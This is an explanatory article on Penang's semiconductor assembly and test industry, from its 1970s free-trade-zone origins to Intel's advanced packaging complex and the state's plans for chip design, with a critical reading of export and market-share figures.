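# Penang's semiconductor assembly and test industry in the AI chip supply chain

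## How did Penang become a centre of chip assembly and testing?

Penang is a state of about 1.8 million people on the north-west coast of Peninsular Malaysia, made up of an island and a strip of mainland. Since the early 1970s foreign companies have sent silicon wafers to Penang, where factories cut them into chips, package the chips, test them and ship them on. Intel, the memory maker Micron and a joint venture between AMD and the Chinese company Tongfu all run plants in the state. For decades the industry treated packaging and testing as low-value work. Processors for artificial intelligence (AI) have raised the value of this work, because many of them join several pieces of silicon in a single package.

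### The steps of chip making

Brown and Linden's *Semiconductor Engineers in a Global Economy* divides the industry into design, fabrication, and assembly and packaging. Designers lay out a circuit in software, and a fabrication plant, or fab, builds many copies of it on a silicon disc called a wafer. Engineers call fabrication the front end and everything done to the wafer afterwards the back end, which is the work Penang does.

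The back end starts with wafer sort, which some companies do at the fab. Fine needles touch the metal pads of each die (one piece of silicon, still part of the wafer), and a tester records which dies work. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Next, die attach fixes each good die to a metal frame or to a small circuit board called a substrate.

The die still needs electrical paths to the outside. In wire bonding, a machine welds metal wires thinner than a hair from the pads on the die to the frame. In flip-chip connection, the die has tiny solder bumps on its face instead of wires. A machine turns the die over and melts the bumps onto the substrate, which attaches and connects it in one step. Encapsulation then seals the assembly in plastic or under a lid. The factory runs a final test on the finished part before shipping it.

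In the 1960s, workers did most chip assembly by hand. Ed Pausa, who joined Fairchild Semiconductor in California in 1959 and later ran National Semiconductor's overseas plants, described the early lines to Craig Addison in *Oral History Interview Ed Pausa*. Workers sat less than a metre apart, each at a microscope, and lined up every die and wire by eye. The bonding machines of the time handled fewer than a hundred units an hour.

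Assembly made up the bulk of a chip's cost, according to Chip History's *Going Off-Shore*, and when Fairchild sent managers to look at Hong Kong, they found labour at 12 cents an hour. Distance mattered little because the parts were tiny and valuable and cost almost nothing to fly. In 1969, according to Science for the People's *Runaway Electronics*, Americans making radios and televisions earned about 18 times as much per hour as workers in Taiwan. US customs law also encouraged assembly abroad. *Employment lessons from the electronics industry* (Alic and Harris, 1986) points to two tariff items, 806.30 and 807, under which a company that brought goods home from assembly abroad paid duty only on the value added there, which was very low where wages were very low.

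Most fabs stayed behind because they depended on expensive equipment and skilled technicians. According to *Trade and Labor in the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, by Barbe, Kim and Riker, the front end is still largely in high-income countries, while much of the back end is in lower-wage countries.

### A port without a trade

Penang's economy had long depended on trade. The East India Company opened a trading post there in 1786, and the island became a free port where merchants from Sumatra, Burma and southern Thailand could trade without paying duty. After Malayan independence in 1957, the federal government promoted Port Swettenham, near Kuala Lumpur, and by the early 1960s Penang's trade had dropped by 15 to 20 per cent, according to EHM's *Penang's industrialization and economic transformation 1960s to 1980s*. Indonesia accounted for about half of Penang's trade in 1962. The next year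 it began its campaign of "Confrontation" against the new Malaysian federation, and this helped to cut Penang's total trade by nearly 40 per cent.

The federal government then withdrew Penang's free-port status. *Growing with Global Production Sharing* (Athukorala 2011), the fullest economic history of the state's industry, dates this to 1967, while EHM gives 1969. Athukorala puts unemployment at the end of the 1960s at 9 per cent, or 16 per cent including the underemployed. Most later accounts quote only the 16 per cent figure. By then, Penang's income per head had fallen to 12 per cent below the national average.

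Penang's first chief minister, Wong Pow Nee, had already opened industrial estates on the mainland, where factories made steel, textiles and sugar, mainly for Malaysian buyers. They created few jobs. In 1968 only 24 firms in the state employed 200 people or more, by EHM's count, and 70 per cent employed ten or fewer. Voters removed Wong's government in 1969. Lim Chong Eu, whose new party Gerakan had campaigned on employment, became chief minister and held the post until 1990.

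Lim took his plan from Robert R. Nathan Associates, an American consultancy that the federal government had hired to study Penang. The consultants estimated that Penang had 80,000 surplus workers, and they saw little scope for farming and none for mining. They expected Western electronics companies to look for cheap labour to do repetitive work, and argued that Penang should offer it.

Lim carried this out through the Penang Development Corporation (PDC), a state body founded in November 1969. Hutchinson, in *A look back at how Penang learned to shine*, explains that Lim chose the PDC because it could hire its own economists and planners, while the state government's senior officials were federal civil servants on loan. The PDC had a core staff of 105 by 1974. It started with RM5 million (about US$1.6 million) from the state and then raised much of its money by buying and reselling land.

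A Malaysian state has little power over taxes, so Lim also needed the federal government's support. He backed Abdul Razak, who headed the emergency government after the ethnic riots of May 1969, and in 1972 he took Gerakan into the ruling coalition. The customs department opposed duty-free zones, arguing that Penang would use them to regain its free-port status, but Razak overruled it.

### The zone and the companies

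Parliament passed the Free Trade Zone Act in 1971, and the Bayan Lepas zone, beside the island's airport, opened in 1972 (in January according to EHM, in August according to Athukorala). The zone was treated as outside Malaysia for customs purposes. Companies there imported materials, components and machinery duty-free, and paid no sales or excise tax on their exports. With permission, they could sell up to a fifth of their output in Malaysia, but they owed import duty on those goods. The PDC leased them land below the market rate. Companies with "pioneer status" also paid no income tax for a fixed period, although exporters could obtain this status anywhere in the country.

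National Semiconductor came first. Its representatives walked into the PDC's office on a Friday evening in 1971 with a long technical questionnaire. Chet Singh, the general manager, could not answer it, so he suggested they spend the weekend at the beach and promised them the answers by Monday. His staff worked through the weekend to meet the deadline, and later turned the answers into a guide for other investors. Singh told Athukorala this story almost forty years later, and it reflects well on him, but Pausa's recollections from the company's side broadly agree with it. He found Penang "just very easy to work with".

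AMD and Intel followed in 1972. Their founders, like National's chief executive Charlie Sporck, had worked at Fairchild. InvestPenang, the state's investment agency, calls the AMD plant the company's first assembly factory in Penang, and Intel's *International Expansion for Assembly* describes a five-acre site that was Intel's first production facility outside the United States. Intel started with 100 employees, according to *Intel Microelectronics* by MIDA, Malaysia's federal investment agency, and had about 1,000 three years later. On 1 May 1975 a fire destroyed all of Intel's plant except the cafeteria. The staff kept up production by working evening and night shifts in other manufacturers' factories, and the rebuilt plant opened in early 1976.

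Sources disagree on basic facts about these years, including the size of Intel's first investment. AMCHAM Malaysia's *Intel Malaysia* gives it as RM1.6 million, while SoyaCincau's *Intel Malaysia from a muddy paddy field to a manufacturing powerhouse* (2023) gives it as US$1.6 million, a much larger sum. Intel's own history shows only that the investment was less than the US$2.5 million lost in the fire.

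Hewlett-Packard opened a semiconductor division on 6 September 1972, according to the Hewlett-Packard Company Archives' *Made in Malaysia*. Hewlett-Packard, Hitachi and Clarion of Japan, Bosch of Germany, and Litronix, a maker of light-emitting components that is now part of Osram, are among the "Eight Samurai" of local legend. MIDA's *Powering the Penang Dream for half century* dates all eight arrivals to 1972, while Athukorala spreads the last five over the years to 1975. EHM also lists Motorola and ITT, which are not among the eight, as present by the middle of 1972.

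Headcounts for the whole zone are less reliable. Athukorala cites about 2,000 workers in seven foreign plants in 1975, which is hard to reconcile with Intel's 1,000 workers and National's usual plant size of about 2,000. By 1980, according to Hutchinson, 25 electronics assembly firms had created 25,000 jobs in the state. Manufacturing had grown from 12.7 per cent of Penang's output in 1970 to 40 per cent.

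### Why Penang?

Tax incentives are the weakest of the usual explanations. Pausa remembered Malaysia's as very similar to Singapore's. They may have kept Malaysia among the candidates, but every Malaysian state offered the income-tax holiday, so it gave companies no reason to choose Penang over Malacca. The zone did give them a reason, since Penang's was the first in the country, though other states later copied it.

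Low wages explain more, but they alone don't explain why Penang became a centre rather than another city in the region. National had opened in Singapore in 1968 and went to Penang because pay and rents in Singapore were rising. But it also went to other cities with cheap labour. Pausa lists operations in Penang in 1971, Malacca in about 1972, Bangkok in 1973 and Bandung, in Indonesia, in about 1974.

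Penang also had, at the right time, an agency that solved problems for companies. The PDC met companies one at a time and went back to them after they had invested. When ships' anchors occasionally cut the power cable from the mainland, the authorities switched off some households to keep the factories running. Athukorala concludes that the island's inherited advantages, including English-language schools and good port and airport facilities, would have achieved little without Lim's government. His evidence relies heavily on Singh and on Lim's own account, so this conclusion should be treated with some caution. The PDC also made mistakes. It put money into shipbuilding, mushroom growing and a radio factory of its own. Much of this failed, though to its credit the PDC let the failed ventures close.

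Timing deserves more weight than the local histories give it. Around 1970 National needed roughly one new plant a year because assembly still required so many workers. Automation began in about 1974 or 1975, once manufacturers had put microprocessors into the bonding machines, and output per worker then rose sharply. By the mid-1980s National was closing or selling plants and concentrating production in fewer, larger ones. Pausa said its managers had learned that cheap labour did not guarantee the lowest production cost. A state that opened its first zone in 1980 would have been offering workers to an industry that needed fewer of them. By then Penang had trained technicians, toolmakers and a dozen or more neighbouring firms in the same trade, and National had placed its most productive line for simple logic chips there.

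Wages and timing explain why chip assembly moved to South-East Asia. The work of the Penang Development Corporation (PDC) better explains why so much of it settled on Penang Island, and the resulting cluster helps explain why it stayed.

### Who did the work, and who supplied the factories

Critics at the time pointed to low pay and poor working conditions. Multinational Monitor (1980) reported that women made up 90 per cent of assembly workers in Penang's electronics plants, some 19,000 women in 19 factories. Isis Women's *Profile of Women in the Electronics Industry* records that those in the Bayan Lepas zone earned an average of M$3 to M$4 a day in 1977 (US$1.20 to US$1.60 at the exchange rate it gives). Promotions were rare. Multinational Monitor (1989) later put pay in Malaysian electronics at M$5 to M$7 a day and described three-shift working, eight hours at a microscope and severe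 eye strain.

These were campaigning publications, but less partisan sources support their main points. Four-fifths of the workforce in the 1970s and 1980s did jobs that required little or no skill, according to research that Athukorala cites. Pausa recalled that in a downturn National would lay off 1,000 people from a plant of 3,000 or 4,000 and hire a similar number a year later. In 1969, however, tens of thousands of people had no work at all, and by 1980 Penang's income per head was 13 per cent above the national average.

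The other criticism was that the factories had few links to the local economy, importing their materials and exporting their products. Local materials did make up only 3 per cent of the raw materials used in Penang in 1976 and 11 per cent in the early 1980s. By 2005 the share was still only about 18 per cent, though that figure covers the electronics industry in all of Malaysia. The zone's rules were partly responsible. A foreign company in the zone imported its inputs duty-free, while a Penang workshop hoping to supply it paid duty on the same inputs. The government did not extend the foreign firms' incentives to local ones until 1986.

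Local suppliers emerged, mostly in toolmaking. In 1974 Teh Ah Ba, a physician who liked to invent machines, set up a workshop behind his clinic with RM500 and made fixtures for the chip plants. Loh Kim Teow's family foundry, which had produced window grilles and fencing since 1948, moved into precision parts in the same decade. Intel helped both businesses grow. In 1984 it cut its local tooling suppliers to three and paid them premium prices for a steady volume of orders, expecting them to spend the profits on better equipment. It also trained them and later helped them find other customers. By 2007 Teh's company, Eng Teknologi, had sales of more than RM500 million and plants in several countries. Sales at Loh's company, LKT, passed RM300 million in the same year. In 2010 a Singaporean aerospace manufacturer took a majority stake in LKT and renamed it.

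Four younger companies are now the usual examples of local success. Inari is an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, which packages and tests radio-frequency chips for other firms. It has long earned most of its revenue from one American customer, Broadcom. ViTrox, founded by former Hewlett-Packard engineers, makes machines that inspect chips and circuit boards with cameras. Pentamaster builds test and automation equipment, and Hutchinson counts it among the Penang firms that have become multinationals. Greatech makes automated production lines for solar-panel manufacturers and electronics companies.

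These firms disprove the claim that a zone of foreign assembly plants could never produce local engineering companies, but the complaint about dependence has more support. Inari relies largely on one buyer's orders, and an equipment maker's sales rise and fall with its customers' spending on new factories. In 2007, foreign companies made up about a fifth of Penang's manufacturers and accounted for more than 85 per cent of sales.

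### The size of the industry now

Penang's chief minister, Chow Kon Yeow, announced on 14 August 2026 that the state had exported more than RM350 billion of electrical and electronic (E&E) goods in the first half of the year, over 80 per cent more than a year earlier. He added that Penang consistently supplies more than 60 per cent of Malaysia's E&E exports (Entrepreneur Asia Pacific, *After Building a Chip Manufacturing Hub, Penang Wants a Bigger Slice*).

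Malaysia exported RM387 billion of chips and other semiconductor devices in 2023, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia captures 13% of global packaging, assembly and testing services market share* (2024). Semiconductors made up 66 per cent of the country's E&E exports that year, according to AMRO's *NIMP 2030 and Semiconductors* (2024), so total E&E exports were about RM590 billion. If Penang sold RM350 billion in six months of 2026 and that was 60 per cent of the national total, Malaysia exported about RM580 billion in half a year, nearly as much as in all of 2023.

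That increase is startling but possible in a year when the industry association SEMI (2026) reported that world chip sales were heading for US$1 trillion. The chief minister's starting figure also looks sound, because his growth rate implies about RM190 billion for the first half of 2025, which fits the earlier national totals. But his statement is the only source for the increase since then, and it needs confirmation from the trade tables of Malaysia's statistics department before anyone relies on it.

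His word "consistently" is harder to accept. In text it supplied for SEMI's *Penang Skills Development Centre*, InvestPenang reported that Penang exported RM210 billion of E&E goods in 2019 and accounted for 50 per cent of Malaysia's combined exports of E&E goods and scientific instruments for the years from 2014.

Export totals are also a poor measure of what Penang earns. The price of a processor leaving Bayan Lepas includes the wafer, which was made in another country, and that price changes with the market. Athukorala found that Malaysia's electronics exports grew after 2001 almost entirely because prices rose, while volume stayed flat. Similarly, an 80 per cent rise in export value during an AI boom could reflect a much smaller rise in the number of chips.

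Nearly every article on the subject also cites a figure of 13 per cent for Malaysia's share of the world's chip assembly and testing. The figure covers the whole country, not just Penang, and sources define it differently. Malaysia's deputy prime minister was already using it in May 2023, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia aims to account for 15% of the global semiconductor market* (2023). A year later SemiMedia presented it as a share of the market for packaging and testing services, which would mean a share of revenue. In 2026 MIDA's *Advanced Packaging* gave it as 13 per cent of the world's packaged chips, which is a count of units. An Austrian trade report from go-international gives it as 13 per cent of outsourced capacity, which would exclude Intel's plants because Intel packages its own chips.

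The 13 per cent figure is best read as a rough estimate of Malaysia's share of chip assembly and testing. Shares of revenue, units and outsourced capacity would all equal 13 per cent only by coincidence, and the figure has not moved in three years of rapid change. It is not a share of the whole chip industry, though official targets blur the distinction. Bernama, the national news agency, reported in 2026 that the government wants 14 per cent of the global semiconductor market by 2029. That would be a small increase if the target covered only assembly and testing, but an enormous one if it covered all chip sales, including design and fabrication.

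InvestPenang estimated from Malaysian and United Nations trade data that Penang alone supplied about 5 per cent of the world's semiconductor exports in 2019.

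## What do Penang's factories do for AI chips?

Penang's factories package and test processors and storage for the servers that run AI. No company has confirmed that the factories package AI accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the arithmetic. Intel has built a complex on the island that could package them, and plans to spend US$2.7 billion on equipment for it in 2027 and 2028.

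### Why AI processors need several dies

A fab prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, or reticle, onto the wafer. With standard equipment, one exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, which normally limits the size of a single die. AI accelerators reached this limit some years ago, so designers who want more circuitry have to join several dies.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. Suppose a wafer has on average one fatal defect in every 10 square centimetres, scattered at random. About 45 per cent of 8-square-centimetre dies would have no fatal defect, compared with about 82 per cent of 2-square-centimetre dies. A factory that tests the small dies first and joins only the good ones throws away much less silicon.

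AI chips also need advanced packaging because of memory. The numbers that make up a large AI model do not fit on the processor die, so the processor has to fetch them from memory repeatedly. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with more than a thousand data connections to the processor. The wiring on an ordinary circuit board is too coarse for so many connections, and long wires waste power, so the stack has to sit right beside the processor, connected by the very fine wiring that advanced packaging provides.

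These packages are getting larger quickly. In late 2026 Intel began making the first batches of one about 120 millimetres on each side. Its processor and memory dies have a combined area of nine reticles, according to GeekRadar's *Intel's 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). That is about 77 square centimetres, a little over half the package's area. Intel plans to fit at least 12 memory stacks into packages of this size, compared with the eight typical today, according to TrendForce's *Intel Ramps Up Advanced Packaging* (2026).

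### How EMIB and Foveros join dies

The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC leads this market with a method called CoWoS. TSMC lays the dies side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on the substrate. The interposer has to extend under all the dies, so it becomes expensive as packages grow.

Intel's EMIB replaces the sheet with small pieces of silicon, called bridges, that carry wiring. Intel embeds them in the substrate where the edges of two dies will meet. A machine then attaches the dies by flip-chip so that each one overlaps a bridge. Tiny, closely spaced bumps connect the die to the bridge, and larger bumps connect the rest of the die to the substrate. Resin then fills the gap under the dies.

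Intel said at a briefing on 4 December 2026 that a package 80 millimetres wide uses 12 bridges and one 120 millimetres wide uses 20, according to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026). Intel hopes eventually to build one 240 millimetres wide with more than 200 bridges. The newest version of EMIB, EMIB-T, adds vertical channels through the bridge so that power can reach the dies from directly below. HBM needs this because a busy memory connection draws a lot of current and works badly if the supply fluctuates.

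EMIB's main attraction is its lower cost, since it uses much less silicon than an interposer. Intel makes this argument to sell EMIB, but the geometry supports it. The main drawback is that a large substrate bends as it heats and cools, which can pull the bumps out of line. Fewer packages also fit on each substrate panel as the packages get bigger.

Failures at this stage are expensive because the good dies are already in place. If each of 20 bridges had a 99.5 per cent chance of working, about one package in ten would still fail. *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) put EMIB-T yields at 90 per cent in August. According to GeekRadar, Intel did not disclose the yield for 120-millimetre packages at the December briefing, so the August figure may not hold for those packages, which matter most.

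Foveros starts from a wafer instead of a substrate. In the process Intel (2026) describes at its New Mexico plant, a machine places chiplets on a base wafer, whose wiring will connect them. An oven bonds them in place, another machine fills the gaps under and around them with epoxy, and water-cooled blades cut the wafer into separate units. Each unit then goes onto a substrate like an ordinary die.

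Foveros lets a designer make each circuit on the process that suits it and stack the results, with very short connections between the layers. But the manufacturer has to pay for an extra layer of silicon under the whole assembly and needs cleaner rooms, more like a chip fab's, than ordinary packaging does. Heat is also harder to remove when one working die sits on top of another. Intel also sells a version that uses EMIB bridges to connect several Foveros stacks.

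### Intel and Project Pelican

In 2021, almost fifty years after opening its first Penang plant, Intel announced a US$7 billion packaging and testing plant in Malaysia, with production due in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Intel to Inject $208M in Malaysia to Expand Chip Packaging* (2025). The resulting advanced packaging complex, at Bayan Lepas, is known as Project Pelican.

The 2024 date passed without production. Intel lost US$16.6 billion in one quarter that year and cut its capital spending. By early 2025 it had paused the project indefinitely and moved the last group of engineers from Penang to New Mexico, according to CRN Asia's *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year* (2026). Malaysian-born Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025. That July, Intel said it would move packaging work from Costa Rica to its plants in Vietnam and Malaysia.

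The project was moving again by December 2025. Tan met Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, on 1 December and promised a further RM860 million. Two days later, InvestPenang's *Intel CEO's Meeting with Penang Chief Minister* (2025) reported that the plant was 99 per cent complete. It still lacked its completion certificate, according to Buletin Mutiara's *Penang govt and Intel set to deepen further collaboration*. In March 2026, Anwar announced that a first phase, covering assembly and testing for advanced packaging, would start later that year (Free Malaysia Today's *Intel's advanced packaging complex, assembly manufacturing in M'sia to kickstart this year* (2026)). The complex will also sort and prepare dies and handle both EMIB and Foveros.

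Production has begun only in a limited sense. 권 (2026) wrote in *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화*, his account of the December 2026 briefing, that construction was 99 per cent complete and that first-phase assembly and testing would start before the end of the year. 권 of inews24 added that PG18, a new back-end plant, had already begun initial operation and would open formally in January 2027. Neither reporter described volume shipments of EMIB or Foveros packages from Penang or identified Penang as the site for the first 120-millimetre packages.

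The 99 per cent figure had not changed in a year, which suggests that the building is essentially finished but lacks machines. The plan to spend US$2.7 billion on equipment and automation in 2027 and 2028 is consistent with this.

The various published costs are easier to reconcile than they look:

- **US$7 billion** was the commitment of 2021. Free Malaysia Today lists a second pledge, made in 2023, of RM30 billion over ten years for Penang and for Kulim in neighbouring Kedah. But US$7 billion was worth about RM30 billion in 2021, so this is probably the same money announced twice.
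- **RM12 billion** is what Intel had spent on infrastructure by December 2025. At the exchange rate used for the RM860 million announcement it comes to US$2.9 billion, which is the cost that Evertiq's *Intel to invest additional $208 million in Malaysia* (2025) gives for the plant.
- **US$200 million** is the RM860 million, or US$208 million, rounded down. TrendForce treats it as money to finish Pelican, while Anwar described it more broadly as money for assembly and testing in Malaysia.

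If all of this and the US$2.7 billion still to come count towards Intel's original US$7 billion commitment, the company will have spent about US$5.8 billion of it by the end of 2028.

Intel needs outside customers to keep the machines busy. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Its agreement covers future chips for the Azure cloud service but does not specify a chip or a package. At the December briefing, Intel also named Amazon Web Services and Cisco as packaging customers. Orders from Google and Nvidia remain unconfirmed, though Nvidia was reportedly considering Intel for up to a quarter of the packaging of its next-generation Feynman processors (Liang, 2026, *Intel targets entry-level advanced packaging, draws interest from Google and Amazon*). None of the confirmed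 orders is publicly tied to Penang.

Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, raised his forecast for packaging revenue from hundreds of millions of dollars to "well north of $1 billion" and expects gross margins of about 40 per cent, in line with Intel's other products, TechSpot reported. In June 2026 Intel made advanced packaging a separate business under Seok-Hee Lee, a former head of the memory maker SK hynix (Intel, 2026). Intel has always treated packaging in Penang as a cost to keep down, but if Zinsner is right, it will sell some of that packaging as a product.

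### AMD's plant and Tongfu

In October 2015, AMD announced that it would sell most of its packaging business to Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company now called Tongfu. Tongfu paid about US$371 million for 85 per cent of two plants, one in Penang and the other in Suzhou, China, and AMD kept 15 per cent of each. After the sale closed in April 2016, AMD no longer had to finance the factories by itself, and Tongfu gained a large customer and experience with complex processors.

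The Penang joint venture, TF-AMD, packages and tests AMD processors, including those for PCs and servers. It later expanded to Batu Kawan, an industrial area on the state's mainland, with a planned investment of about RM2 billion.

TSMC does the most difficult packaging for AMD's MI300 series of Instinct accelerators, which launched in 2023 and compete with Nvidia's. It stacks the compute dies on base dies and joins them to HBM on an interposer. TF-AMD could handle a later step such as final testing, but there is no public confirmation that it does. For now, Penang's role is more certain for AMD's server processors, many of which work alongside accelerators in AI servers.

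### Memory, equipment and contract packaging

Micron opened a second Penang plant, at Batu Kawan, in October 2023. It assembles and tests flash memory, solid-state drives and memory for PCs. AI data centres buy many solid-state drives to store training data, but these drives are a different product from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron packages its HBM in Taiwan and chose Singapore for a new plant.

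Lam Research, an American company, supplies equipment to chipmakers and doesn't make chips itself. Its Batu Kawan factory, opened in 2021, builds machines that fabs use to etch wafers and coat them with thin films. HBM depends on this kind of equipment because the vertical channels that connect the layers of a stack start as holes etched through silicon.

ASE of Taiwan, the world's largest OSAT company, has worked in Penang since the 1990s. It opened its fifth plant there in February 2025, partly to meet AI-related demand, but its most advanced work is still concentrated in Taiwan.

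Chipbond, another Taiwanese OSAT, opened a plant at Batu Kawan on 9 February 2026 for close to US$200 million. According to MIDA's *Chipbond Technology Strengthens Malaysia's Advanced Semiconductor Ecosystem with New Penang Facility* (2026), each month the plant can put solder bumps on 10,000 wafers and make 100 million wafer-level packages. The factory builds these packages, which are hardly larger than the die, before cutting the wafer. Officials called this advanced packaging, and it is advanced compared with wire bonding. But wafer-level packages of this kind do not join processors to HBM, and Chipbond specialises in display driver chips.

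Intel, Lam and Micron chose to expand in Penang before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and set off the rush for accelerators, so the dates do not support the common local account that all these investments are part of an AI boom. Lam and Micron more likely wanted sites outside China, as other companies did at the time because of US tariffs and then the pandemic, though neither was leaving China altogether. Chipbond came later, but its chairman spoke of assuring customers of "stable and continuous supply", which also sounds more like spreading risk than seeking AI orders. AI demand better explains why Intel revived Pelican after shelving it and why ASE is filling its new floor space.

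Malaysian-owned firms are further behind. In July 2026 the government announced a RM185 million project to move them from basic assembly and testing into the advanced packaging that AI chips use, according to The Star's *RM185mil to drive advanced chip packaging* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Intel plans to spend on equipment in Penang over two years.

### One AI processor from design to server

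Intel now lets customers join or leave its packaging process at any stage, so it can package accelerator dies made in another company's fab. Suppose a cloud company in the United States designs an accelerator, orders the dies from TSMC and chooses Intel's EMIB for the package. The table shows the accelerator's path to the server.

| Step | Where it usually happens | Penang's part |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the accelerator | Mainly the United States | Does not lead this work |
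| Fabrication of the processor dies | Taiwan | Does not do |
| Production of HBM | Mainly South Korea | Does not do |
| Production of the substrate | Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere | Does not do at scale; Kedah is expanding |
| Sorting and preparation of dies | Taiwan, the United States | Could do, at Pelican |
| Joining of dies and HBM with EMIB | New Mexico, South Korea | Could do, at Pelican |
| Final test of the package | Usually near the packaging plant | Does for ordinary processors; could do for accelerators |
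| Packaging of the server's main processor | Several countries, including Malaysia | Does |
| Assembly of the server | Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere | Could do, in its electronics factories |

Penang's possible share is in the second half of the list. Penang is also near a supplier of one of the most important parts. The Austrian company AT&S plans to invest €1.5 billion to €2 billion in Kedah to make substrate cores and advanced circuit boards, with AMD among the customers behind the expansion, according to Xinhua's *Malaysian PM lauds AT&S investment amid AI demand surge* (2026). The plant belongs in Kedah's figures, but a packaging factory in Penang could use its products.

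### Taiwan, South Korea and New Mexico

Taiwan has the strongest position because TSMC both makes and packages the dies there. A customer deals with one supplier, and if a package fails, the engineers who made the dies are close by. ASE and other contract packagers take on work that TSMC doesn't have the capacity for. Penang has no advanced fab, so it has to receive every processor die by air.

SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea, and building an HBM stack is itself a form of advanced packaging. Intel has also set up its EMIB process in the country, at a Songdo plant that belongs to Amkor, an American OSAT. TrendForce describes this as the first time Intel has outsourced packaging of this kind.

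New Mexico is the closest comparison because Intel runs both sites. Intel says its factory there, Fab 9, opened in January 2024 as part of a US$3.5 billion investment in advanced packaging. The company also received US$500 million from the US government for the site. Fab 9 runs Foveros, and its engineers had a head start of more than two years on Pelican, helped by colleagues who moved from Penang during the freeze. Penang can offer lower costs, half a century of experience in high-volume testing and a large building ready for machines. It will probably take methods that engineers in the United States have already developed and run them at higher volume, much as it did in the 1970s, but this time Amkor's plant in Songdo can compete for the same Intel work.

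## Can Penang move from assembling chips to designing them?

Engineers in Penang already design chips, but mostly for foreign companies. Intel and Altera, a maker of reprogrammable chips, have employed designers there since the 1990s, and the companies own the designs. The state now wants local firms to design and own their own chips. Several have products, but they still need customers, and Penang has few experienced engineers available.

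### What designers, fabs and packagers earn

Higher gross margins in chip design explain the ambition. Gross margin is the share of sales left after production costs. Nvidia, which designs accelerators but owns no fab, reported a gross margin of 75 per cent for the year to January 2025. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processor dies, reported 56 per cent for 2024. ASE and Amkor, the two largest OSAT companies, reported about 16 and 15 per cent for the same year.

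Suppose a designer with Nvidia's margin sells an accelerator for $100 and keeps $75. The other $25 covers the wafer, the memory, the packaging and everything else. If $5 of that goes to a packager with a 15 per cent margin, the packager keeps 75 cents.

However, this comparison overstates the advantage of design. The designer has to pay its engineers out of that $75, and must start paying them years before it knows whether the chip will sell. Nvidia is also the most successful designer of the AI boom, while many young design companies close without selling a chip in volume. And if Intel earns its forecast margin of about 40 per cent on advanced packaging, some back-end work will pay far better than it used to.

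Malaysia's economy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, still puts design first. "The value starts with intellectual property," he said in an interview that SEMI (2026) cites. In the chip industry, intellectual property (IP) mostly means the rights to a circuit design. The owner can have the chip made and sell it, or license the design to other companies for a fee.

### Plans and money

Penang was late to develop policy on chip design. Chief Minister Chow Kon Yeow launched Penang2030, a general vision for the state, in 2018, promising higher household incomes and a greener, better-connected Penang. It had no large chip-design programme of its own. The Penang2030 website did not cover chip design until after the state had announced a design park and an academy in 2024.

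The federal government published its National Semiconductor Strategy in May 2024. The strategy offers RM25 billion of fiscal support and sets a national target of at least RM500 billion of investment in its first phase. Another national target is at least ten Malaysian companies in design and advanced packaging, each with annual sales of RM1 billion to RM4.7 billion, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific.

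Penang's own programme, Silicon Design @5km+, is much smaller. The name refers to the short distances between its sites around Bayan Lepas. MIDA reports that Chow put the cost at RM120 million over five years. The state committed RM60 million and asked the federal government for the other RM60 million. At the launch in December 2024, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, approved RM50 million (MIDA's *Penang semiconductor hub project to get RM50mil federal support*).

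The programme tries to remove the costs that stop small firms from finishing a chip. A design team first decides what the chip should do and describes its circuits in code. Verification engineers simulate the code to find mistakes, and physical designers turn it into a layout that a fab can print. The fab then makes a few prototypes, which engineers measure and usually have to correct. Each step needs expensive software or equipment that a company with ten employees would use for only part of the year.

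InvestPenang's *Penang Officially Launched “Penang Silicon Design @5km+” Initiative* (2024) names partners for most of these steps. Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys supply the design software. SilTerra, a Malaysian fab, is among the partners helping with shared wafers, which let several companies split the cost of a prototype run. Inari and Globetronics offer packaging. In February 2026 the state added a laboratory for measuring prototypes, open to any chip-design company in Penang.

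Eligible companies can receive up to RM2 million a year in support. At that rate, the state's RM60 million would support six companies for five years, so most of Penang's designers will get much less or nothing. The whole programme is worth RM110 million, or about US$27 million, while designing one leading-edge processor costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to industry estimates. The money can help a company make a power regulator or a small AI chip for a camera, but it is too little to develop a competitor to Nvidia's accelerators.

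A separate federal deal gives Malaysian companies some designs to start from. In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs, US$250 million over ten years. A local company can build a chip around an Arm processor instead of designing the processor itself, which saves years of work. The company then owns the rest of the chip, while Arm keeps the rights to the processor. The deal is national, but Penang's academy already teaches Arm courses.

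The most ambitious goal is in the draft Penang Structure Plan 2040, the state's long-term land-use and development plan. It aims to make Penang a leading semiconductor design hub in South-East Asia by 2040, according to Bernama's *Penang Eyes Becoming Leading ASEAN Semiconductor Design Hub By 2040* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 9 September 2026. Its economic targets are modest by comparison, with manufacturing planned to grow by 4.4 per cent a year, down from 5.9 per cent in 2025. Manufacturing growth is a poor measure of progress in design because it includes locally owned and foreign-owned chips alike. Sales or licence income at Malaysian-owned design companies would be a better measure.

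### Fifty companies, but how many designers?

Penang had 18 of Malaysia's 20 chip-design companies in May 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Penang launches academy to support IC design and digital park* (2024). InvestPenang's *Penang Opens Shared Lab for IC Design Validation & Characterisation* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the number of these companies in the state had grown from 25 to more than 50 since the programme began.

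The starting figure is doubtful. InvestPenang counted more than 40 "IC design-related" companies, local and foreign, when the programme began in December 2024. Either the agency changed its definition or most of the growth came before the programme had spent much money. The number rose by about ten companies in the 14 months after launch, which is respectable but well short of doubling.

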